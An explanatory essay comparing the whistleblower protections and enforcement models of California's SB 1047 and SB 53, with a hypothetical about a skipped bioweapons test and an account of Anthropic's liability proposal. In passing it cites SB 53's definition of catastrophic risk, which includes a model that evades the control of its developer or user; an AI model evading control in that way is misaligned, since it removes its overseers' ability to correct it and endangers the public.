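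By the end of August the protections were much broader. Section 22607 of *SB 1047*, in the text that Newsom vetoed, would have protected two kinds of report to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces employment law. An employee could report that a developer was breaking its safety duties, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The second kind of report could concern any AI model, including one too small for the bill's other rules to cover. For both kinds, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the information indicated the problem.

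The bill also defined "employee" broadly. Besides ordinary staff, the term included corporate officers, and contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisors who helped to assess, manage or address the risk of critical harm. An outside expert hired to look for dangerous capabilities would have had the same protection as a member of the developer's own safety team. The bill barred developers and their contractors and subcontractors from silencing or punishing employees who reported. A testing firm, for example, could not have dismissed one of its own staff for reporting on a developer that was its client.

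The ban on silencing employees covered their terms of employment, so a developer could not have used a confidentiality agreement to stop a protected report. The section also prohibited false or materially misleading statements about the safety and security protocol if they violated other state law.

### SB 1047's internal channel, notices and public release

Every developer of a covered model would have needed a reasonable internal process for anonymous reports. To use it, an employee would have needed only to believe in good faith that the information showed the developer had breached its safety duties or any other law, made a false or materially misleading statement about the protocol, or failed to tell employees about known risks. The developer would have had to give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response.

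Employees of contractors and subcontractors who worked on covered models could use the same channel, with the same anonymity and protection against retaliation. The developer had to keep reports and responses for at least seven years and share them at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except anyone implicated in a report. If a contractor was accused in a report, the developer also had to keep that contractor's leadership informed of the investigation.

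Developers also had to tell employees working on covered models about these rights. They could either display a notice in every workplace and give the same information to new and remote staff, or send a written notice each year and make sure employees acknowledged it.

If a developer retaliated, the employee could ask a court for a temporary or preliminary injunction. The Attorney General could also sue for the civil penalty that already applied to violations of section 1102.5. Unlike the much larger penalties for breaching safety duties, this penalty did not depend on harm or an imminent risk.

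Unlike SB 53, the bill would have let the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner publish an employee's complaint, or a summary of it, if they concluded that doing so would serve the public interest. They would first have had to remove confidential information and anything likely to pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. The bill would not have protected employees who went to the public themselves.

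### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 began as a bill mainly about whistleblowers. The March 2025 version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, did not require safety frameworks or incident reports. It protected any employee of a covered developer who reported a "critical risk" or a false statement about how the developer managed one. The committee received no timely letters of opposition. By September, Wiener had added the transparency duties and limited the new whistleblower protections to a smaller group of employees.

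The final protections are in a new chapter of the Labor Code, starting at section 1107. They apply to every frontier developer, including those with revenues below $500 million, although only large developers must provide the anonymous internal channel. Employees may not always know whether their employer is a frontier developer, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use to train a model. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers in January 2026.

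Most of the chapter applies to a "covered employee", which the California Legislature defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety ...". A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies, and a salesperson almost certainly doesn't.

Many employees are neither clearly covered nor clearly excluded. The Labor Code chapter has its own definition of a critical safety incident, slightly wider than the one that governs companies' incident reports. It includes the theft of a model's weights if the theft leads to loss of property, even if nobody is hurt. The Institute for Law & AI therefore suggested that anyone working on information security might count as a covered employee, since preventing theft is part of the job. On a narrow reading, only the people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risks would count.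 The institute thought the language was broad enough to cover most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court might have to decide.

### What a covered employee can report, and to whom

A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for a protected report, or use a rule, policy or contract to prevent one. The report can go to any of four recipients:

- the Attorney General
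- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

The law does not define "federal authority". The Institute for Law & AI interpreted the term broadly but doubted that it includes members of Congress. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, isn't on the list. Employees can still report violations of law to it under section 1102.5 because it is a government agency.

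Covered employees can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the hotline statute, the Attorney General must keep the identities of the caller and employer confidential during the initial review. The summary mentions no such guarantee for later stages. The institute's criticism that the outside channels have no confidentiality requirement is therefore not quite right about the hotline.

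The information must show that the developer either violated SB 53's transparency rules or is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Violations of the transparency rules include failing to follow a framework, not publishing a required report and making a false statement. The danger need not involve any violation of law, so the second condition closes part of the gap in section 1102.5.

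The danger test first requires a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. The deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI pointed out that this definition excludes a cyberattack that a human hacker directs with the model's help, however much damage it does.

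The danger arising from that risk must be specific and substantial. A test result showing that a particular model can guide a novice through making a pathogen might meet this standard, but a general belief that advanced AI might one day kill people would not. The danger must also be to public health or safety, so an employee who foresees a purely financial disaster may not qualify, even though $1 billion in losses can count as a catastrophic risk.

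As in SB 1047, employees can report dangers from their employer's smaller models. The Labor Code chapter applies only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model, but the reported danger can come from any of their foundation models, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it.

### Reasonable cause and good faith

To be protected, employees need "reasonable cause to believe" that their information shows a violation or a danger. This standard depends on what a sensible person would conclude from the same evidence, so it can protect employees who are honestly mistaken, but not those whose fears are groundless. The Institute for Law & AI called the standard generally friendly to whistleblowers.

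The anonymous channel that large developers must provide has a lower standard. A covered employee can use it on a good-faith belief, meaning one that is honest but not necessarily well founded. Legislators could be more lenient here because the information stays inside the company, where someone can check it before it does any damage.

The two standards leave a gap. Suppose a covered employee reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion through the anonymous channel, and the company works out who sent the report and fires them. The institute concluded that the employee would have used the channel properly but would have no retaliation claim under SB 53, because the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause.

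SB 53's internal reporting channel resembles the one in SB 1047, apart from its coverage. The company must send monthly updates to the person who reported, and must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep the records for seven years or to open the channel to contractors. According to the sponsors, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal reporting processes in 2025, so the requirement would make an emerging industry practice compulsory.

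SB 53 also addresses contracts more directly than section 1102.5 does. Frontier developers may not enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report that section 1102.5 protects. An exit agreement would breach this rule if it forbade an evaluator to tell the Attorney General about a violation, but not if it only forbade the evaluator to criticise the company on television.

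### What happens after retaliation

SB 53 moves much of the burden of proof in retaliation lawsuits from the employee to the company. Employees usually have trouble proving why a company acted against them, because managers seldom write down that they fired someone for whistleblowing and can usually cite another reason, such as a missed deadline or a conflict with a colleague.

The employee must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. If a company fired an evaluator a month after a report and blamed missed deadlines, evidence of a few late documents might not persuade a court.

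A court must also grant appropriate temporary relief before the case is over if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. It must consider whether the retaliation would make other covered employees afraid to speak up. The order could presumably return an employee to work, and it stays in force even if the company appeals. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

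If the employee wins, the court may order the company to pay reasonable attorney's fees. Lawyers are more willing to take a case if the other side may have to pay them, which helps a dismissed employee who may be facing one of the richest companies in the world.

The state's penalty for retaliation is small. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it is the Labor Code's usual maximum of $10,000 per violation. The maximum for breaching the transparency rules is $1 million per violation. An employee's lawsuit is a bigger threat to a large developer, since it can lead to damages as well as an injunction. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses noted that the bill did not clearly specify which state body should enforce its whistleblower protections.

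SB 53 keeps the reports more confidential than SB 1047 would have. It exempts them from California's public records law and gives the Attorney General no express power to publish them. The Attorney General can share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the reports, without details that would identify the people who made them.

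### All employees, or only covered ones?

Accounts of SB 53 differ on whether it protects every employee. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says employers must notify "all employees" of their rights, but the statute requires notice only to covered employees. Some of the confusion may come from an earlier version of the bill, analysed by the Senate Judiciary Committee, which protected all employees and required notice to all of them.

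An employee's protection depends on what they report. SB 53 leaves the general whistleblower law, section 1102.5, intact and expressly preserves the right of staff outside the covered group to report violations of SB 53. Section 1102.5 therefore protects every employee of a frontier developer who reports a suspected violation of SB 53, but only covered employees are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI reached the same conclusion and described the result as two tiers.

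The general law is nearly as strong for those who can use it. According to the institute, any employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a violation can get the same shift in the burden of proof and the same kind of injunction. Employees whom SB 53 doesn't cover lack its right to warn of a danger that is still legal, its guaranteed notice, and its anonymous channel. If a company lets them use the channel anyway, section 1102.5 probably protects their reports of violations, because the people who run the channel have authority to investigate.

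Before 2026, a large developer generally broke no law by ignoring its own published safety plan. Doing so is now illegal, and California's general whistleblower law protects any of the developer's employees who report it.

### Three people learn of a skipped test

Suppose a large frontier developer publishes a framework promising to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. The developer then releases a model without running the test so that it can meet a launch date. Three people find out: an engineer who builds the company's billing software, a safety evaluator on its staff, and a self-employed contractor hired to help test the model.

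The engineer is an employee but not a covered employee. The company violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its framework, so section 1102.5 protects a report to the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services, another government agency, the engineer's manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The engineer has no guaranteed access to the anonymous channel.

The evaluator is a covered employee and can rely on both section 1102.5 and section 1107.1(a)(2), SB 53's clause on violations. Section 1107.1(a)(2) covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or another covered employee with the power to investigate. The evaluator can also use the anonymous channel under section 1107.1(e), which requires only an honest belief that the company skipped the test.

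The contractor has the least protection, despite perhaps knowing as much as the evaluator. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 covers independent contractors, although the Institute for Law & AI thought that someone who worked full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. The contractor can still call the Attorney General's hotline, which is open to anyone with information about a possible violation. But SB 53 does not stop the company from ending the contract in response, and its ban on restrictive contracts applies only to agreements that silence covered employees.

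The timing of the report also matters. If the framework promised a test before release, the company may not have broken that promise until it releases the model. An engineer who reports a week before the launch might have a weaker claim to protection than one who reports the day after, when the warning is less useful. Timing is less of a problem for the evaluator, because a danger can exist before any violation occurs.

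If the framework never promised the test and the company has otherwise complied with the law, skipping the test is legal, and section 1102.5 does not protect the engineer for reporting it. The evaluator can still use section 1107.1(a)(1), the clause on dangers, but must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. A missing test shows only that nobody knows what the model can do. The evaluator would have a stronger case with further evidence, such as a result showing that the company's previous, less capable model had come close to giving dangerous help.

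In a third variation, the company removes the promise from its framework just before the launch. SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the change. An engineer who checks the company's website during that time will find a promise that the company seems to have broken. The engineer could probably still report it safely, having reasonable cause to believe there was a violation even if there wasn't one.

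Under the August 2024 text of SB 1047, all three could have reported the skipped test to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner under section 22607. The bill required the developer to assess before release whether its model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, whatever the developer's own plan promised. The developer would have struggled to show that it had done this if it hadn't tested for one of the most obvious dangers. The contractor would have counted as an employee because they worked on testing. Even without a violation, all three could have reported an unreasonable risk.

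| | Engineer outside the safety team | Safety evaluator | Contractor hired for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, framework promised the test | Protected by section 1102.5 | Protected by sections 1107.1(a)(2) and 1102.5 | Not protected |
| SB 53, framework did not promise the test | Not protected | Protected by section 1107.1(a)(1) if the danger is specific and substantial | Not protected |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Protected by section 22607 | Protected by section 22607 | Protected by section 22607 |

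General whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois protect employees who report lawbreaking or warn of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York's law also covers contractors.

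## The case for enforcing safety duties before a harm

An employee's warning about a skipped test does little good if the state can't act on it. Supporters of SB 1047 wanted the state to be able to act before a model hurt anyone. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a youth organisation now called Encode. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also backed it.

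Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence and relied on companies' own assessments of risk. It also did not impose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for a catastrophe even if it had been careful. Bengio made the same case a week later in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), a reply to Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill.

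### A catastrophe cannot be undone

Supporters seldom set out their main argument in full, but it runs roughly like this:

1. A future model could help someone kill a great many people.
2. A court can make the developer pay afterwards, but no payment compensates the dead.
3. Testing a model and adding safeguards before release makes such a disaster less likely.
4. The state should therefore be able to enforce those precautions before anyone is hurt.

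Wiener (2024) supported the first premise with expert opinion and the companies' own statements in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, a letter to Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress who opposed the bill. He cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon and warned that "today we cannot defend against those things". Wiener added that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models.

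This was not evidence that any existing model could cause a catastrophe. In an explanation quoted by the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2024, Wiener accepted that current models did "not yet possess hazardous capabilities". He was worried about the next generation. More computing power predictably improves a model's average performance, but its performance on any one task is harder to predict. A developer that trains a model with ten times the computing power of its last one can be fairly sure that the new model will be better overall, but can't know without testing whether it will be better at designing a virus.

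Supporters also thought legislators would have little time to react. The committee quoted a report in which Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, warned that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for "concrete harms".

Some investors dismissed the risks as science fiction. Bengio and colleagues answered that if the risks were fictional, companies "should have no issue with being held accountable for mitigating them". That is a good reply to objections to liability after a catastrophe, because a company that thinks a catastrophe impossible should expect to pay nothing. It works less well as a defense of duties before a harm, because audits, tests and delays cost money whether or not the danger is real.

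The third premise was the one Anthropic disputed. It doubted that the state would know which precautions prevent catastrophes. Supporters had two answers, one of which was that the companies had already said what the precautions were.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Wiener returned to this argument more often than to any other:

1. The largest developers have publicly promised to test their models for dangerous capabilities.
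2. Nobody can enforce those promises, and a company can abandon them.
3. A law requiring the same tests would cost little to a company that meant to keep its word, and would bind one that didn't.
4. The state should therefore write the promises into law.

Developers had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024. Wiener (2024) warned two investment firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that these commitments "may shift and change as companies change leadership and face new competitive pressures". After the veto, Wiener said that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public" (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024).

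The argument depends on the law requiring roughly what the companies promised, but SB 1047 required more. It called for yearly outside audits and a plan good enough to satisfy a court, so a company that intended to keep every promise could still have had reasons to oppose the bill.

SB 53 fits the argument better because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. But developers can still rewrite those frameworks, so they can legally change their promises under pressure, a risk Wiener warned about in 2024.

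### Competition between developers

Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and testing thoroughly whether a model could help someone make biological weapons would take two months. If only one company runs the test, the other reaches customers first. Both might prefer that everyone test, but neither wants to be the only one. A law that requires both to test removes that disadvantage.

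Bengio and colleagues wrote that the public can't rely on voluntary commitments while companies have "such massive incentives to do otherwise". Wiener used the same reasoning for SB 53. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, his office said that turning voluntary commitments into law would "establish a level playing field".

This reasoning works only if the law covers all competitors and requires about the same of each. Wiener told the investors that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The bill would also have let a court compare a developer's safety plan with those of its rivals, but SB 53 has no such provision. SB 53 stops developers from breaking their promises but lets them compete by promising less, so a company that promises a two-day test in its framework can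 lawfully beat one that promises a two-month test.

Wiener also argued that a careless company could hurt its more careful competitors. The San Francisco Public Press reported that he told a hearing in September 2025 that if the state did nothing and something went "badly awry", the public reaction could squelch innovation. This argument should appeal to companies that doubt the state's competence, because rules written in a hurry after a disaster would probably be worse than anything in SB 1047.

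### The lab employees' statement

On 9 September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited Newsom's decision, current and former employees of the leading AI companies published a statement supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113, and by the end of the month the bill's sponsors claimed more than 120.

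The signatories included Hinton, who used to work at Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's superalignment team; Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Tech.co, 37 of the signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind.

The signatories wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", including wider access to biological weapons. They called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and adopt reasonable safeguards. Their claim of feasibility was important because it answered the objection that nobody knew how to do this, and some of them had worked on AI safety for years.

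The statement is weaker evidence about how the state should enforce such tests. Anthropic also thought developers should test their models, but it disagreed with Wiener about penalties and standards. The 37 signatories were a small share of the companies' staff, and employees who worried about catastrophes were presumably the most likely to sign. Still, the signatories had nothing obvious to gain by contradicting their employers in public.

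In a separate letter, reported in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*, former OpenAI employees behind the "Right to Warn" letter went further, saying they had resigned because they "lost trust" that the company would develop its systems safely and honestly. Their complaint is more relevant to whether the state should rely on companies' promises because it concerned a particular company's conduct.

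### Aircraft, medicines and nuclear power

The other answer to Anthropic's doubt was that governments already enforce safety duties before a harm in other industries. Bengio and colleagues wrote that deliberate effort by industry and government had made aircraft and medicines "remarkably safe and reliable". They complained that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer regulations than "sandwich shops or hairdressers". Max Tegmark, a physicist who backed the bill, compared it with the clinical trials that the US Food and Drug Administration requires before a company can sell a drug. Advocates of AI regulation also often mention nuclear power.

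As an argument, the comparison goes:

1. Governments check other technologies that can kill many people before exposing the public to them.
2. Those checks have made the technologies much safer.
3. Advanced AI may be at least as dangerous.
4. Governments should therefore check advanced AI before release.

The second premise depends on what regulators can measure. American rules require an airliner's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service for at least three seconds. Engineers can check this by bending a wing until it breaks. Regulators also expect manufacturers to show that a failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, on the order of once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can estimate this because they have long records of how often pumps, valves and sensors fail.

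Nuclear regulators similarly rely on well-understood physics and the failure rates of components. A common American benchmark is that damage to a reactor's core should occur less than about once in 10,000 years of operation. An operator's estimate of that rate could be wrong, but an inspector can ask how the operator calculated it and which components it depends on.

Medicines are a closer comparison, because researchers often don't fully understand how a drug works. A company gives the drug to some patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to others, then counts how many in each group recover and how many have side effects. Agreement on which outcomes to count matters more to the regulator than a theory of how the drug works.

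An AI regulator in 2024 would have had no comparable numbers. Developers had tests for dangerous capabilities, but no agreed threshold at which a model became too dangerous to release, and no history of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a failure rate. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, that the data behind an AI system can change and affect its performance "in ways that are hard to understand". Misuse makes the problem harder because a determined attacker may use a model in a way that its testers never tried, whereas patients in a drug trial resemble those who will later take the drug.

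The first premise also needs qualifying, because regulation often followed accidents. In 1938, Congress first required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, a year after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people. Nuclear power is the better precedent for acting early, because Congress provided for licensing private reactors in 1954, three years before the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened.

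Bengio and colleagues also cited Boeing as a warning against letting a company regulate itself. The example is awkward for SB 1047 because, in the same letter, they had offered the bill's reliance on "company self-assessments of risk" as proof of its light touch. The outside audits would have partly addressed this problem, but auditors need a standard to judge companies against.

The comparisons support a duty to test. Aviation and medicine got their numbers by testing, and a regulator that waited for the numbers before requiring tests would never have had them. The comparisons don't support a fixed pass mark for AI models, and SB 1047 didn't contain one. When Lofgren objected that the standards in the bill did "not yet exist", Wiener pointed to the Seoul commitments and to draft guidance that NIST had issued in July 2024. He added that waiting for completely clear standards would mean never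 legislating. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to House Democrats who opposed the bill, noted that developers would not have had to follow NIST's guidance. This is a fair defence of the bill's flexibility, but it implies that a judge would have had to decide what counted as reasonable care with only draft guidance and other companies' practices to go by.

### Would the bill have jailed developers?

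The startup accelerator Y Combinator organised a letter claiming that people who write AI programs "could go to jail" if they did not foresee how others would misuse the programs. The claim, quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, was about the certificates of compliance that executives had to sign under penalty of perjury.

Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. Honest mistakes, wrong predictions about a model and harm caused by a model are not perjury. The text supports Wiener, because no version of the bill made it a crime to build a model that somebody else misused.

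The fear was easier to understand under the March version of the bill. As the Senate Judiciary Committee described it, that version also applied the penalty of perjury to the developer's prediction, before training, of whether a model would be dangerous. Even so, it treated a developer that had made a good-faith error as compliant if the developer reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model.

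Wiener removed the perjury clause in August. Calvin wrote that the amended bill "imposes no new criminal liability", while existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would still apply to the new statements of compliance.

### Would it have reached startups?

Supporters answered this charge by pointing to the bill's $100 million threshold for computing costs. Wiener told the investors that this meant "only large labs, not startups". Bengio and colleagues said that such costs were out of reach "for all but the largest startups". Their version is the accurate one, because the bill did not exempt a startup that had raised enough money to train a model of that size.

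Startups that adapt other companies' models had a different worry, which the August text settled. A company that spent less than $10 million on computing power to fine-tune a covered model was not a developer and had no duties, and no agency could change that figure. Calvin explained that only the company's own spending counted, so a startup would not take on duties because someone else had already fine-tuned the same open model.

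Wiener also reminded the investors that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the developer's size. He wrote that SB 1047 let the Attorney General sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but the text of 3 July, two days after his letter, contradicted him by allowing penalties without any harm. Pirate Wires' *Groundswell of Opposition to AI Bill 1047* (2024) reported that in August the chief legal officer of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, sent Wiener 14 pages arguing that his defence made claims "inconsistent with a plain reading" of the bill. Wiener's account of the Attorney General's power was also odd, because a bill that worked that way would have made the state wait for a catastrophe before suing.

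### Supporters who thought the amendments gave away too much

Some supporters of SB 1047 criticized its August amendments. Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, who founded the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, wrote in *California SB 1047* (2024) that the technology lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They objected most that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before any harm occurred. They compared this with holding an offshore oil company accountable for its practices only after a disastrous spill.

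The amended bill kept penalties for imminent risks and made injunctions easier to seek, so the comparison overstates the change. In the oil example, the state could have gone to court once it had evidence that a blowout was close, but it could not have fined the company for skipping an inspection on a rig that seemed to be running normally. That is when a fine is most useful, because a skipped inspection is often why nobody knows a blowout is close, so the complaint was partly right.

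Eleveld and Jaisimha still hoped SB 1047 would become a foundation for later laws if it passed, but they feared legislators would decide it "took care of all that" and stop there. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, was less critical, saying that the changes had loosened legal liability but that the bill's framework was "still intact".

Earlier concessions had also upset supporters. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained that a change to the definition of a covered model had "severely" weakened the bill. The March text had covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations, even if its developer had used less computing power. By July the bill no longer included that test, so a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power would have had no duties under it.

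Wiener defended the August changes as "very reasonable" and noted that he had not accepted everything Anthropic wanted, according to ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle*.

### What supporters said about SB 53

The compromises of 2025 went further. SB 53 started without a standard of reasonable care, and amendments removed its outside audits and most of its maximum penalty before it passed. Supporters disagreed about whether what was left was worth having.

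Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, defended it to the San Francisco Public Press as "evidence-generating policy". He argued that "we don't really know what the harms are going to be", so the state should first make companies disclose what they know and then use that information to write better-targeted rules. Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored both bills, also welcomed the new law when Newsom signed it.

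Woodside's argument was more modest than the one supporters made for SB 1047 in 2024, which was that enough was already known to require reasonable precautions. His argument also answers the objection that the state doesn't know what to require, since a state that doesn't know has good reason to start by collecting evidence. But it depends on the evidence arriving early, and the September amendments delayed some of it. Under the final text, a developer doesn't have to report the theft of model weights until somebody has been hurt, even though Woodside himself explained that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards.

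Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, criticised that change. She told the Public Press that the theft of weights should be "a huge, huge red flag" for the authorities, because it comes before the injuries and can cause them. She preferred New York's RAISE Act, which required reports of events that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

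Tsalidis was less troubled by the smaller penalty. She thought that even a low fine sends a message to a company, and that with no fine there would be "absolutely no reason to comply". The Public Press calculated that a maximum of $1 million for an event that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. That figure is slightly misleading, because the penalty punishes a breach of the transparency rules and doesn't replace the damages that victims' families could seek in court. The newspaper also asked Wiener's office who had made each edit and why. A spokesperson replied that the office was "unable to answer these questions".

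Outside audits came back in another form a year later, when Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell had endorsed SB 813 in an open letter that called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet". According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both measures. The register must be ready by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may conduct the audits it covers. SB 53, as Newsom signed it, does not require a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

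## The case for liability after a harm, with little enforcement before it

In its letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic agreed with SB 1047's supporters that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it would not support the bill as it stood. It wrote that models would very likely become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk. It wanted a law, and promised to support SB 1047 if legislators made all the changes it asked for. It disagreed with Wiener about who should decide, before any harm occurred, whether a company's precautions were good enough.

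### Why the state might choose the wrong precautions

Anthropic argued from its own experience that clear safety rules are hard to write. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety plan of its kind in the industry, was less than a year old. The company's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent months drafting it, yet the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It argued that officials who had never built a frontier model would probably do worse.

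The state's mistakes might also last longer, because a company can rewrite its own policy as soon as it finds a fault, while a mistaken legal rule could hold the whole industry to poor practices until the law changed. The July text, for example, required developers to specify repeatable tests before training, which can take months. Anthropic called this impractical and compared safety plans to "wet clay". It also distrusted the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have had a broad, vague mandate and no firsthand experience of developing frontier models.

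The July bill was less prescriptive than this criticism implies, since the division's guidance was not binding. But a cautious company might have followed the guidance to avoid a lawsuit over its protocol, even where its own researchers thought the guidance was wrong.

Later events partly support the company. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a third version of its policy, citing what it had learned about the "shortcomings" of earlier ones. A statute modelled on the first version would probably have needed changing too. However, the revisions show how freely a company can change a commitment it made only to itself.

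### The three-part proposal

In place of the bill's standards, Anthropic proposed the following:

1. Companies developing models that cost more than $100 million to train would have to write and publish a safety and security protocol. The state would neither prescribe nor enforce its contents.
2. Before a harm, the state would only make sure that companies published their protocols and did not misrepresent whether they were following them.
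3. If a catastrophe occurred, and a protocol fell short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had partly caused the catastrophe.

The company called the third part the core of the proposal. For example, a terrorist might use a model to make a pathogen after the model's developer skipped a test for this kind of help that other developers had run on their own models. If the test would have led the developer to add a safeguard, the developer would share liability with the terrorist. In court, the developer would probably argue that the terrorist could have made the pathogen without the model, so skipping the test did not materially contribute to the harm.

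The detailed amendments at the end of the letter were milder. They made the quality of the protocol "a factor" in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care, so a court could have found a protocol poor and still ruled for the developer.

Anthropic thought this approach would leave decisions about precautions to the people who knew most about the models, and would remove the need for a new agency. It also expected the approach to appeal to honest sceptics, who could decline to guard against risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". But most of the peril would fall on members of the public, who would lose their lives if a developer wrongly dismissed a danger, while the developer would lose money. The proposal therefore works only if the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful enough in advance.

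The company also wanted courts to judge developers against best practices for AI safety that it said did not yet exist. It said these practices would emerge as companies published and revised their plans, which would serve as a public record of what developers believed reasonable care required. A court would have one advantage over a regulator, since it would know which disaster had happened and could ask which precaution would have prevented it, but the developer would have had to guess in advance.

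### The enforcement it kept

The phrase "deterrence model" suggests that the state would have had to wait for a catastrophe. In fact Anthropic kept three grounds for acting before one:

- a company's failure to develop, publish or implement a protocol
- materially false statements about the protocol
- imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety

The word "implement" significantly broadens the second part of the proposal, which mentioned only publication and honesty. A developer that skipped a promised test without saying so would not have lied, but it would have failed to implement its protocol, and the state could have acted before anyone was hurt.

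The proposal was stricter about broken promises than the bill that reached Newsom, which tied penalties to harm or danger. SB 53 follows Anthropic's approach.

The proposal was much weaker if the developer had never promised to run the test, because the state could then have acted only against an imminent catastrophic risk.

Anthropic also wanted weaker state powers and a longer reporting deadline. It proposed replacing the deletion of a dangerous model with "full securing", in which the developer would delete all but a minimal number of copies and keep those under strict security. It asked for 15 days to report a safety incident, arguing that a 72-hour deadline would distract people dealing with the incident. SB 53 later adopted the 15 days. Anthropic's request to narrow the whistleblower clauses was part of a separate dispute.

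### The letter of 21 August

Legislators accepted many of these changes in August and rejected others. In a letter to Newsom signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed that the bill's benefits now "likely" outweighed its costs, but said it was not certain, and it did not ask Newsom to sign.

The main benefit the company saw was that developers would need safety plans and would have to be honest about them. Some developers still had no plan in August 2024, others were vague about theirs, and nothing prevented a developer from misleading the public about its test results. The company also welcomed the link between a developer's liability and the quality of its plan. In July it had cited the youth of AI safety research as a reason against detailed rules. It now added that this was also a reason to push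 companies to invest in the research.

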